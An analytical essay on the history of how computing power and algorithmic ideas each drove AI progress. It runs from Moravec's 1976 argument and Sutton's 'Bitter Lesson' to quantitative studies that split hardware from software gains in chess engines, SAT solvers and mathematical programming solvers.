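In May 1976 Hans Moravec, a graduate student in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that a lack of computing power was slowing the field's progress. He compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the computer that most American AI researchers used.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated each image as a million points. He estimated that the eye takes in ten images a second and that the visual cortex is deep enough to apply a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each one. That makes 10,000 operations per second on million-point images. A carefully written PDP-10 program would need 160 seconds for one such operation, so the visual system would be 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times faster. Moravec reduced this factor to 100,000, because a program may not have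 to apply every operation to every part of the picture and a general-purpose computer is more versatile than the optic nerve. He also made a cruder estimate for the whole nervous system, based on 40 billion neurons that can each switch a thousand times a second, and again got a factor of about a million.

Moravec compared AI with the history of flight. Building an aircraft with a weak engine is very difficult, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the aerodynamics afterwards. He claimed that most AI problems already had "known brute force solutions" that were impractical only because existing machines were too slow. In his view, researchers were instead spending their time looking for solutions that needed less computing power and might not exist.

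McCarthy replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He called the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false". By Moravec's own figures, processing one picture completely would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model of the machine would need only about nine hours. McCarthy argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on at least one picture.

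This is a good argument against the word "known". It is weaker against Moravec's view that researchers needed more power, because he also argued that faster machines would let them compare many schemes by experiment. Someone who waits 44 hours to test each change can try fewer than 200 changes a year. McCarthy partly accepted this. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought existing computers might reach it if programmed well enough. But he also wrote that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec wanted.

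### The stall near 1 MIPS

Twenty-two years later, Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) gave a historical version of the argument. He measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and found that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing was becoming much cheaper, but AI researchers were moving to much cheaper machines, which offset the gain. In the mid-1960s, military funding gave them access to $10 million machines. By the early 1980s they were using $100,000 minicomputers, and by the end of the decade $10,000 workstations. After 1990 the price of their machines had little further to fall, so the power available to each program began to rise, passing 100 MIPS in 1997. In the same few years, programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove themselves across the country.

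A few fields escaped the stall. In *The big freeze*, Moravec (1998) names chess, whose prestige attracted computer companies, and oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where results were valuable enough to pay for the largest machines. Chess programs improved steadily throughout the period, as one would expect from his explanation.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether AI progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one any researcher had. If the typical computer mattered, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If the best one mattered, Moravec had to show that no AI researcher had a fast machine before 1990, and Hanson thought some had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

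During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec adapted his robot program in half a dozen ways to run on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, while his desktop workstation already provided 20. He reported that other AI laboratories had the same experience and hardly used their Connection Machines.

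He also worked through Hanson's suggestion with a small model in which the price of computing power halves every year. In the model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations have machines fast enough for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with a hundred times as much power each would have them by year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries, because many contributions depend on luck and are therefore more likely when more people are trying. He thought ideas would become the bottleneck if computing power grew much faster than the number of researchers. Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. Without one, we cannot infer from the stall how much faster AI would have advanced on better hardware.

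Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields. Progress had followed hardware in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by processor speed, and had chosen fields that seemed limited by how much their programs knew. Moravec answered that McCarthy, Newell and Simon had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. In saying this, he conceded much of Hanson's point, since faster processors do not by themselves supply that knowledge.

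### Deep Blue

The basic method of computer chess was almost fifty years old when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1950 Claude Shannon had described a program that looks ahead through moves and replies and scores the positions at the end. Programmers soon found ways to skip lines of play that could not affect the choice of move. Deep Blue's designers added much more compute, using custom chips that examined about 200 million positions a second at their peak. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match them.

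He attributed forty years of progress in chess to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scoring, and "especially a ten-million-fold increase" in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. McCarthy, in his review of Lighthill, had instead predicted that even master-level chess would take more than better search, because programs would have to recognise the patterns behind what players call chess ideas. But the same review also gave a reason to expect gains from search. McCarthy noted that programs usually made mistakes because they had not examined a line of play, and less often because they had misjudged its final position.

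Deep Blue's designers also put in a great deal of chess knowledge. In his notes on Sutton's essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen writes that the machine scored positions with about 8,000 features, many of which came from experts' analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature applied to a rook blocked by a pawn of its own side. If that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it gave for an open path. Its designers considered this critical in the second game of the 1997 match, which Kasparov lost. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, which is a better description than "brute force". Measuring how much each part contributed requires controlled tests, like those in the next section.

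### Go

Go was harder for programs of this kind. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. In 2006 researchers introduced *Monte Carlo tree search*, which doesn't need such a formula. The program plays many quick, partly random games to the end and concentrates on the moves that win most often. Its estimates of the moves improve with the number of games, so more computing power directly improves its play. Programs using this method reached the level of strong amateurs.

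DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks that suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. The networks first learned from human games, and AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had already used self-play in the early 1990s to reach the level of the best human backgammon players. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, but added that it involved a great deal of scaling and an innovation in how the search worked. The extra compute went partly into training the networks and partly into the search during each game. Sutton did not separate the contributions of these two uses of compute from each other or from that of the better search method.

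In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and became stronger than AlphaGo. It then introduced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that human knowledge can hold a program back, though DeepMind also changed the networks and the training, so removing the human games may not explain all of the improvement. McCarthy had written in the 1970s that a successful Go program would certainly need the ability to divide a problem into smaller ones and combine the results. No programmer built that ability into AlphaZero, so if its networks have it, they learned it through self-play.

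### Speech recognition

Sutton begins his account of speech recognition with a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some teams built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used *hidden Markov models*, which were statistical and required much more computation. Sutton reports that the statistical methods won.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, such as parts of sounds. Each state depends only on the one before it and produces a stretch of sound with some probability. The program must find the most probable sequence of states for a recording. With 1,000 possible states and 100 slices of sound, there are 10³⁰⁰ sequences. But the model is a Bayesian network in the shape of a chain, so a program can work along it one slice at a time, in about 100 × 1,000², or 100 million, steps. Mathematicians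 had developed the methods for this by the late 1960s. Faster machines then made larger models practical, but only because the chain structure had already removed the exponential growth.

Sutton's account simplifies DARPA's speech recognition competition. Harpy, the program that met DARPA's targets in 1976, searched a large network of possible utterances, but its designers at Carnegie Mellon University had built that network from hand-written knowledge of grammar and pronunciation. The longer trend fits his argument better. Statistical models dominated speech recognition from the 1980s, and after about 2010 neural networks replaced more and more of the remaining hand-designed parts, using more computation and more recordings.

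*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) agrees with Sutton about the outcome in language processing but explains it differently. It argues that logical descriptions of language were sound, but that people had to write them, and human annotators are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Statistical methods use the annotators' work once, in training, and afterwards need only computation. If this is right, statistical methods won largely because they saved labour. That saving depended on cheap computation, but also on the large collections of text and speech from which the models learned.

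### Image recognition

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in a yearly competition to identify the main object in a photograph. The right answer was not among its five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best rival method. Within a few years almost everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

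Most of the ideas were decades old. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates *backpropagation* to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. This procedure works out how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, appeared in 1982, and researchers first trained one with backpropagation in 1989.

Hooker blames much of the delay on hardware. An ordinary processor handles instructions largely one after another and keeps fetching data through a narrow channel to memory. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, work that splits into many small, independent calculations. Manufacturers had developed graphics chips (GPUs) for video games, but the chips also happened to suit this work, and in the 2000s researchers began to train networks on them. Hooker gives the example of a 2012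 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, by her account, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs. If each could do 1.6 trillion operations a second at its peak and ran at 30 per cent of that, the total was about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Moravec's PDP-10 executed about a million instructions a second and would have needed some 16,000 years to do the same training. But the trained network needs only about 1.4 billion operations to classify one picture, which the PDP-10 could have done in roughly 25 minutes, not counting the time to read the network's 60 million parameters from tape or disk. So McCarthy was right that a 1976 computer with a good enough program could recognise objects, if slowly. But finding that program by learning took far more computation than running it, so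 Moravec was also right that a lack of computing power was holding the field back.

Training data and methods had also changed since 1989, along with the hardware. The competition supplied 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled by hand, a collection that did not exist before 2009. AlexNet's designers also used recent techniques that made deep networks faster to train and less likely to memorise their examples. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes AlexNet as the tipping point at which deep learning began to benefit from GPUs. That description fits the timing, but the labelled photographs had become available only three years earlier, so their effect cannot be separated from that of the GPUs by timing alone.

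### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. His essay of March 2019 uses all four cases. The argument has five steps:

1. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades and continues to fall.
2. A research project lasts only a few years, so researchers treat the available computation as fixed. On that assumption, adding their own knowledge of the problem is one of the only ways to improve a program.
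3. The added knowledge does help at first, and researchers find this satisfying.
4. It also makes programs more complicated and less able to benefit from faster machines, and it takes time away from general methods. Progress levels off.
5. Search and learning continue to improve as computation grows, so programs based on them eventually overtake the others.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build only methods of discovery into AI systems, not what people have already discovered. He thinks the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, are too complex for anyone to write down.

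Cheaper computation alone does not establish this conclusion. Suppose that knowledge of chess makes a program as strong as a rival that searches ten times as many positions. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, the rival reaches that strength in less than seven years. But the first program can also run on the faster machine, and if its knowledge is still worth a tenfold increase in search there, the rival never catches up. The argument therefore depends on step 4, the claim that built-in knowledge loses its value or gets in the way as computation grows. AlphaZero supports this step, but Deep Blue does not, because it won with chess knowledge that its designers had built into the same chips that did the searching.

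Nielsen also objects that Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective without saying whether that means in five years or a hundred. A researcher choosing a method for the next decade learns little from this. Knowledge-based methods may have been the right choice for most of the field's history. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that they became central because scarce computation forced people to simplify. It compares them to a traffic light, which spares a driver from predicting the movements of every nearby car and pedestrian. On this view, the researchers Sutton criticises made sensible use of the machines they had, even if some were slow to change.

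### Human design in general methods

The following week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. A convolutional network can recognise a cat anywhere in a picture because its designers built that ability in. He estimated that learning it from examples would take many orders of magnitude more training. People also choose each network's structure and training procedure, and they add human knowledge by labelling millions of pictures.

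Sutton acknowledges in his essay that modern vision systems use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", so his disagreement with Brooks is partly about how much built-in design is too much. Later work gave Sutton's side more support. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images could match the best convolutional networks if it trained on far more pictures than AlexNet had. With only AlexNet's 1.2 million pictures, it did somewhat worse. The built-in design therefore saved data and computation at small scale but stopped being an advantage at large scale, as expected from step 4. Brooks's point about labels is harder to answer for image recognition, but it does not apply to AlphaZero, which learned from its own games.

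Brooks also gave colour constancy as an example of what networks lacked, and thought that designers should build it in. This ability lets people see a stop sign as red in almost any light. One network for self-driving cars took a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, a mistake that nobody who knows the two signs' colours would make.

Rodney Brooks argued that the right measure was the total cost of a solution, including electricity and human work. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain uses about 20. Chips were also improving more slowly, and some computer architects told him that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Nielsen agreed that the slowdown would gradually weaken Sutton's argument, but still guessed that computation per dollar would grow by another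 factor of a million or more over the next few decades. He expected much of the gain to come from specialised chips, and thought organisations would also spend far more on training.

Nielsen also objects to the choice of examples. Nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and in factoring large numbers, better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips. He thinks that dismissing these as not AI problems risks defining AI as whatever people have failed to program by hand. He quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who suggests that the bitter lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. In physics, where known symmetries are exact, building them in can make an otherwise hopeless learning problem solvable. Rezende's suggestion fits the four cases well, since nobody can write down precisely what a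 cat looks like or what makes a good position in Go.

Sutton's fifth step requires methods that can use the extra computation, and somebody has to invent them. Some readers still turned his essay into the slogan "scale is all you need", which he did not write. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) rejects the slogan, arguing that scale was necessary for recent progress but is not enough to explain it.

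### The hardware lottery

Sutton writes about computation as if it were a single quantity that any general method could use. Hooker argues that this leaves out what kind of hardware people build. Her term *hardware lottery* describes a research idea that wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were held back for decades by unsuitable hardware, then benefited greatly from graphics processors developed for the video game market. Knowledge-based AI was popular up to the mid-1980s partly through the same kind of luck, since the field's main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, handled logic well but were awkward for neural networks. Moravec's trouble with the Connection Machine is another example of the importance of hardware design, because the machine had plenty of processors but they were connected in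 a way that did not suit his program.

The hardware lottery can also hide good ideas. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their difficulty with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other chips made for multiplying large tables of numbers, so testing them at the size where convolutional networks do best takes a lot of computing time. They may be a poor idea anyway. But if general methods win partly because companies design chips for the methods that succeeded in the previous decade, their record is weaker evidence of which method is best in principle.

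Suitable hardware for backpropagation arrived decades after the method did, which is strong evidence that compute limited progress in image recognition and supports that part of Sutton's case. The move from 16,000 processor cores to four GPUs weakens another part, because it depended on people finding a better match between method and hardware.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people regard large language models as the clearest success of the bitter lesson, since they improved enormously as companies trained them with more computation. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that he was not sure they were an example of it. They use massive computation, but they learn from text that people wrote, so training also puts human knowledge into them. He expected them to reach the limits of that text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would be "another instance of the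 bitter lesson".

Patel suggested that a language model could be a good starting point for a system that then learns from experience. Sutton answered that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but that in practice this has always turned out badly because they become attached to that knowledge. AlphaGo fits this claim poorly, since it started from human games, improved by self-play and beat the best human players before AlphaZero surpassed it.

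The exchange also shows how hard the lesson is to refute. It fits the evidence if language models keep improving with more computation, since they are then general methods that scale, and also if something else replaces them, since they then become one more method that relied too much on human knowledge. The lesson therefore cannot help anyone predict which will happen. Sutton claims less for it than many of his followers do. He called it an observation about one seventy-year period and said that it need not apply to the next seventy years.

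### Winners and missing comparisons

Histories like these start from successes. In chess, Go, speech recognition and image recognition, a method that uses a lot of computation eventually won. A fair test would also include cases where more computation achieved little, as with Lighthill's theorem provers and Moravec's Connection Machine. It would also include ideas that researchers gave up too early, but those are hard to count because nobody knows what they would have become. The four successes are also not independent. Three of them relied on neural networks in their later stages, so they partly reflect a single discovery that spread from one field to the next.

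The other difficulty is that no one can rerun history with different hardware. In every case the central idea was years or decades older than the breakthrough, which came when much more computation was available. This makes it very likely that compute was necessary, but not that it was sufficient, because new data and new techniques arrived at about the same time. Separating their effects would require knowing how the new methods would have performed on the old machines, and the old methods on the new ones. Hooker notes that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Nielsen guesses that a system like AlphaZero, built in 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue, but admits that he has no evidence for this.

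## Chess programs and solvers: separating hardware from software

Nielsen could only guess how a system like AlphaZero would have played on 1997 hardware. Researchers can test such guesses for ordinary chess programs, and for programs that solve logical and planning problems, by running an old program on a new machine or a new program on an old one and counting the games it wins or the problems it solves. This is possible because some old programs and computers still work.

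### Search depth and playing strength

Each extra move that a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it has to score. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, describe a game where each player always has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting each side's move separately, leads to 10⁴, or 10,000, positions, and looking six moves ahead leads to a million. In real chess, skipping irrelevant lines of play can at best reduce the roughly 35 moves in each position to about six, the square root of 35.

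Let b be the number of moves per position that the program still has to examine, and N the number of positions it has time for. It can then look ahead by

d = log N / log b

moves. With b = 6, ten times as much compute adds about 1.3 moves, whether N rises from a thousand to ten thousand or from a billion to ten billion.

Chess players measure strength with the *Elo rating*, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. If each extra move of depth added 200 points, ten times the compute would add about 260. Strength should therefore rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. The gains should eventually shrink, because a program that already finds nearly everything important gains little by searching deeper.

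### Sixty years of chess programs

Thompson and colleagues collected ratings for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, along with the number of positions each program examined per second. The ratings before 2006 come from games against people, and the later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship. On average, programs gained 37.6 points a year while their compute grew by 38 per cent a year. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more points, close to the 200 that Deep Blue's designers assumed when planning it. Differences in compute explained 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. The same analysis gave similar results in four other fields.

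| Field | Data points | Change that went with ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | about ⅓ °F less error | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a scale of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

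Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for half or more of the improvement in all five fields. But the share of variation that compute explains is not the same as the share of progress it caused. Chess ratings and compute both rose steadily for sixty years, so anything else that rose steadily would also fit the ratings well. In the same data, the calendar year alone explains 88 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Programmers' ideas also accumulated over this period, and a regression on compute alone attributes their effect to compute. The measure of compute itself includes some software progress, since faster code also lets a program examine more positions per second.

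Thompson and colleagues base their case for causation mostly on experiments by people in these fields. For example, before asking for a faster computer, the US weather agency can let a calculation with a one-hour deadline run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. They add that the owners of these systems would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compute that did nothing. This is convincing evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show how much of the past improvement came from compute.

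Their appendix corrects for the shared trend by comparing changes from one data point to the next. For chess, ten times the compute is then associated with only 93 more points, and compute explains 3 per cent of the variation. They point out that this test is severe, because programmers may take years to make full use of a new machine. It also uses 82 data points, while the main analysis uses 31, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the large drop from 242 points suggests that the shared trend accounts for a good deal of the earlier figure. The result for Go held up much better, at 209 points.

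The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list is a small example of the same problem. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the list's top rating rose almost in a straight line from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008. At that time the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other lists, which had kept their old machines, also jumped, so the new program must have caused part of the rise. The Swedish list jumped roughly 120 points more than the others, and the average program on it gained about the same amount. That is a reasonable estimate of the faster computer's contribution, but it is only possible because the other lists didn't change their hardware.

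### An old program on a new machine

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more direct test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He suggested comparing the best program of the mid-1990s with a current one on the hardware of both periods. Hippke (2021) carried out part of this plan in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, using Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. The Swedish list rated Rebel at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium.

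On a modern computer, Rebel lost all of its first thousand games against Stockfish, one of today's strongest programs. Nobody can rate a player who always loses, because any sufficiently large gap would fit the results. Hippke then rented a large server and ran 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. Rebel won none and drew 18, which by his calculation puts it 941 points behind, give or take 63. Stockfish 13 has a rating of 3630 at that speed, so Rebel's is 2689 on the modern machine, 274 points more than on the Pentium. The faster machine therefore accounts for 23 per cent of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the modern machine.

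Given the uncertainty in the match result, this share could be anywhere from 17 to 28 per cent. The ratings of 2415 and 3630 also come from different lists, and Elo ratings are strictly comparable only among players with common opponents. If the two lists are misaligned by 100 points, the share could be 16 or 28 per cent, depending on the direction.

Rebel had about 200 times as much compute on the new machine, so it gained roughly 120 points per tenfold increase, about half the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found across programs. At their rate, the growth in compute would explain 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year, compared with only 17 at Rebel's rate. Rebel's rate is probably too low for the early decades, when programs searched so little that extra compute helped more, but the difference roughly indicates how much software progress the regression may have attributed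 to compute.

Hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor became about eight times faster between those years, and an increase of that size gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on a list that includes many programs, and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences because the versions only play each other. Because 189 points is 30 to 50 per cent of the gap, Hippke concludes that compute explains that share of recent progress in computer chess. He attributes the lower share for Rebel to diminishing returns. Each further increase in compute adds fewer points, so over a longer period an old program falls further behind even on the newest machine.

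This comparison probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps come from games in which the two versions ran on equal hardware, so they measure only software progress. The total improvement, from the old version on the 2013 processor to the new version on the 2021 processor, is the gap plus the 189 points from hardware. Hardware's share of that total is 33 per cent in one experiment and 23 per cent in the other, much closer to the result for Rebel. Diminishing returns may be real, but these two experiments are weaker evidence for them than Hippke's percentages suggest.

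### Two programs on two machines

The games with Rebel did not test the new program on the old machine. Nobody has measured Stockfish 13 on a 90 MHz Pentium, but Hippke's earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), allows a rough estimate. He limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, could examine, and ran about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older programs. He then matched these limits to the speeds of historical processors. With the compute of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 played at a rating of about 2850. This was Kasparov's level, and beating him in 1997 had required a supercomputer.

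| | Machine of the mid-1990s | Machine of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Old program (Rebel 6) | 2415 | 2689 |
| New program (Stockfish) | about 2850 (approximate, from Stockfish 8 on a 486) | 3630 |

Hardware's share of the gain from the top left of this table to the bottom right depends on whether the machine or the program changes first. If the machine changes first, it adds 274 points and the program then adds 941, so hardware accounts for 23 per cent of the gain. If the program changes first, it adds about 435 points and the machine then adds about 780, so hardware accounts for 64 per cent. Both calculations are correct and use the same four ratings.

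The new machine alone adds 274 points and the new program alone about 435. The remaining 506 points, over 40 per cent of the total, appear only when the new program runs on the new machine. Because this gain needs both, no calculation can determine how much of it is due to hardware. Averaging the two estimates of hardware's share gives about 43 per cent, but hides this joint gain.

The estimate of 2850 may be too low, because Stockfish 13 is stronger than Stockfish 8 and a Pentium is faster than a 486. If the true figure were 3000, for example, hardware's largest share would fall from 64 to 52 per cent. The estimate may instead be too high, because Hippke gave the slowed-down program more memory than an old computer would have had, and because Stockfish 13 scores positions with a neural network, which might run slowly on such a processor. Neither error is likely to make the order irrelevant.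 That would require Stockfish 13 to play at 3356 on the old machine, about 500 points above the estimate.

Long before anyone filled in the table, a participant in *Hardware vs Software*, a discussion on the chess programming forum TalkChess, proposed running modern programs on old machines. He expected them to be hundreds of points weaker and thought this would show that hardware had caused most of the gain. By Hippke's figures, they do lose about 780 points. But old programs on new machines are 941 points behind modern ones, so someone who ran that test could conclude just as reasonably that software had caused most of the gain.

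### Why each gain depends on the other

The formula for search depth helps explain why the gains from hardware and software do not simply add up. A faster machine increases N, the number of positions searched, while a better program often reduces b, the number of moves it has to examine in each position. Suppose a new machine raises N from a million to 100 million, and a new program lowers b from 6 to 3. The old program searches 7.7 moves deep on the old machine and 10.3 on the new one. The new program searches 12.6 moves deep on the old machine and 16.8 on the new one. The new machine adds 2.6 moves to the old program and 4.2 to the new one, so it accounts for 28 per cent of the total gain if the hardware upgrade comes first and 46 per cent if it comes last.

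Programmers also tune their programs to the machines they have. By Hippke's figures, Rebel examined about 90,000 positions per move on the Pentium and the equivalent of 17.5 million on the server. Its developer had no reason to include a technique that only helps at 17.5 million positions per move, and no practical way to test one. Some of the apparent software improvement in the table is therefore adaptation to faster hardware, the possibility Christiano wanted to investigate.

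Faster hardware also helps people improve software. The Stockfish team tests new versions by having them play many games against old ones. On a machine 200 times slower, a test that now takes a day would take more than six months. The table counts any improvement found this way as software, although people might not have found it without the faster machines. It shows what each program could do on each machine but can't show which programs people would have written if hardware had not improved.

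The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Hippke found that Rebel needs about 800 times as much thinking time as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, while machines became about 200 times faster over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, these gains are 2.9 and 2.3 factors of ten, so hardware supplied 44 per cent of the progress. For Stockfish 3, the new software is worth a factor of about 32, or five doublings, and the hardware is worth three doublings, so hardware's share is 38 per cent. This measure avoids the problem of diminishing returns in Elo points, but the factor of 800 holds only at the level of play where Hippke measured it. The same problem of attribution arises with language models.

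### Satisfiability solvers

Satisfiability is NP-hard, so progress on it shows how far people have got in practice with an intractable problem. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 and from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. Unlike Hippke, they measured all four combinations of solvers and computers under the same conditions.

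| Formulas solved out of 200 | Machine of 1999 | Machine of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers, on average | 53 | 80 |
| Three new solvers, on average | 94 | 191 |
| Any of the old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Any of the new solvers | 124 | 198 |

Fichte and colleagues compared new solvers on an old machine with old solvers on a new one. The new solvers solved an average of 94 formulas each, and the old solvers 80. But both groups solved 124 when counting every formula that at least one solver in the group solved. The researchers conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

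As in chess, the other two combinations show that hardware's share of the improvement depends on which change comes first. Going by the averages, it is 20 per cent if the machine changes first and 70 per cent if the solvers do. For whole teams, the new machine alone adds 37 formulas, the new solvers alone add 37, and having both adds another 37 on top of those gains. The new solvers came close to solving all 200 formulas on the new machine, so a harder set might have shown a larger joint gain.

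Individual solvers differed widely from the averages. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old machine and only 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, the winner of the 2019 competition, solved the most formulas on the new machine, but on the old one it solved fewer than the other new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its designers had tuned it heavily to modern hardware.

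A second comparison in the same experiment isolates the effect of one idea, *clause learning*. Early solvers tried values one at a time and backed up whenever they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s, programmers added clause learning, in which a solver works out which choices caused a contradiction and records a new rule that forbids that combination. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written versions of both methods in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware. His plain backtracking solver solved 6 formulas on the old machine and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of faster hardware did not help it. His clause-learning solver solved 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. Yet when a separate program simplified the formulas first, plain backtracking solved 45 on the new machine, more than clause learning could on the old one, so even an outdated method can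 benefit from faster hardware if this step is added.

### Linear and integer programming

In *linear programming*, a solver looks for the best plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. *Integer programming* requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, and this makes the problem NP-hard. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured hardware and software separately. They ran the same code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern processor, which was about 20 times faster. They also ran the best solvers of both periods on the modern machine. On problems that both old and new solvers could solve within a day, the new ones were about 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for integer programming.

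Hardware and software speed-ups multiply, so the total is about 180-fold for linear programming and 1,000-fold for integer programming, whichever change comes first. On a logarithmic scale, hardware supplied 58 per cent of the gain for linear programming and 43 per cent for integer programming. This split assumes that the new machine speeds up the old and new solvers equally, which is not quite true. The new solvers could use eight processor cores at once, while most of the old ones could use only one, so part of the gain credited to software came from hardware that the old solvers could not use.

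These averages also leave out most of the integer programming problems in the newest collection. The old solvers failed on 149 of its 240 problems even with a whole day on the modern machine, while the new solvers finished 123 of those 149 in less than ten minutes each. Extra time rarely helped the old solvers. Across all the collections, they needed between two hours and a day on only 14 problems, so a machine 12 times faster would have brought only those 14 under two hours. Better methods account for nearly all of the growth in the number of problems people can solve.

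Koch and colleagues decline to combine both kinds of progress in one figure, because the result could be almost anything, depending on the time assigned to problems the old solvers failed to finish. If those problems are treated as finished exactly at the time limit, the new solvers come out 37 times faster with a limit of one hour and 335 times faster with a limit of 24 hours. If each failure counts as a hundred times the longer limit, the factor is 8,125.

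Other estimates are far larger. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a speed-up of 780,000 from better integer programming software between 1991 and 2015, and one of 570,000 from hardware between 1993 and 2015, for a total of about 450 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the split is almost even. Robert Bixby found a similar split for linear programming, where machines and algorithms each became about a thousand times faster over roughly the decade to 2001. But the hardware figure in the 2015 paper matches the growth of the world's fastest supercomputers, which came largely from adding processors. A solver on a single computer gets much less, as the factor of 20 shows.

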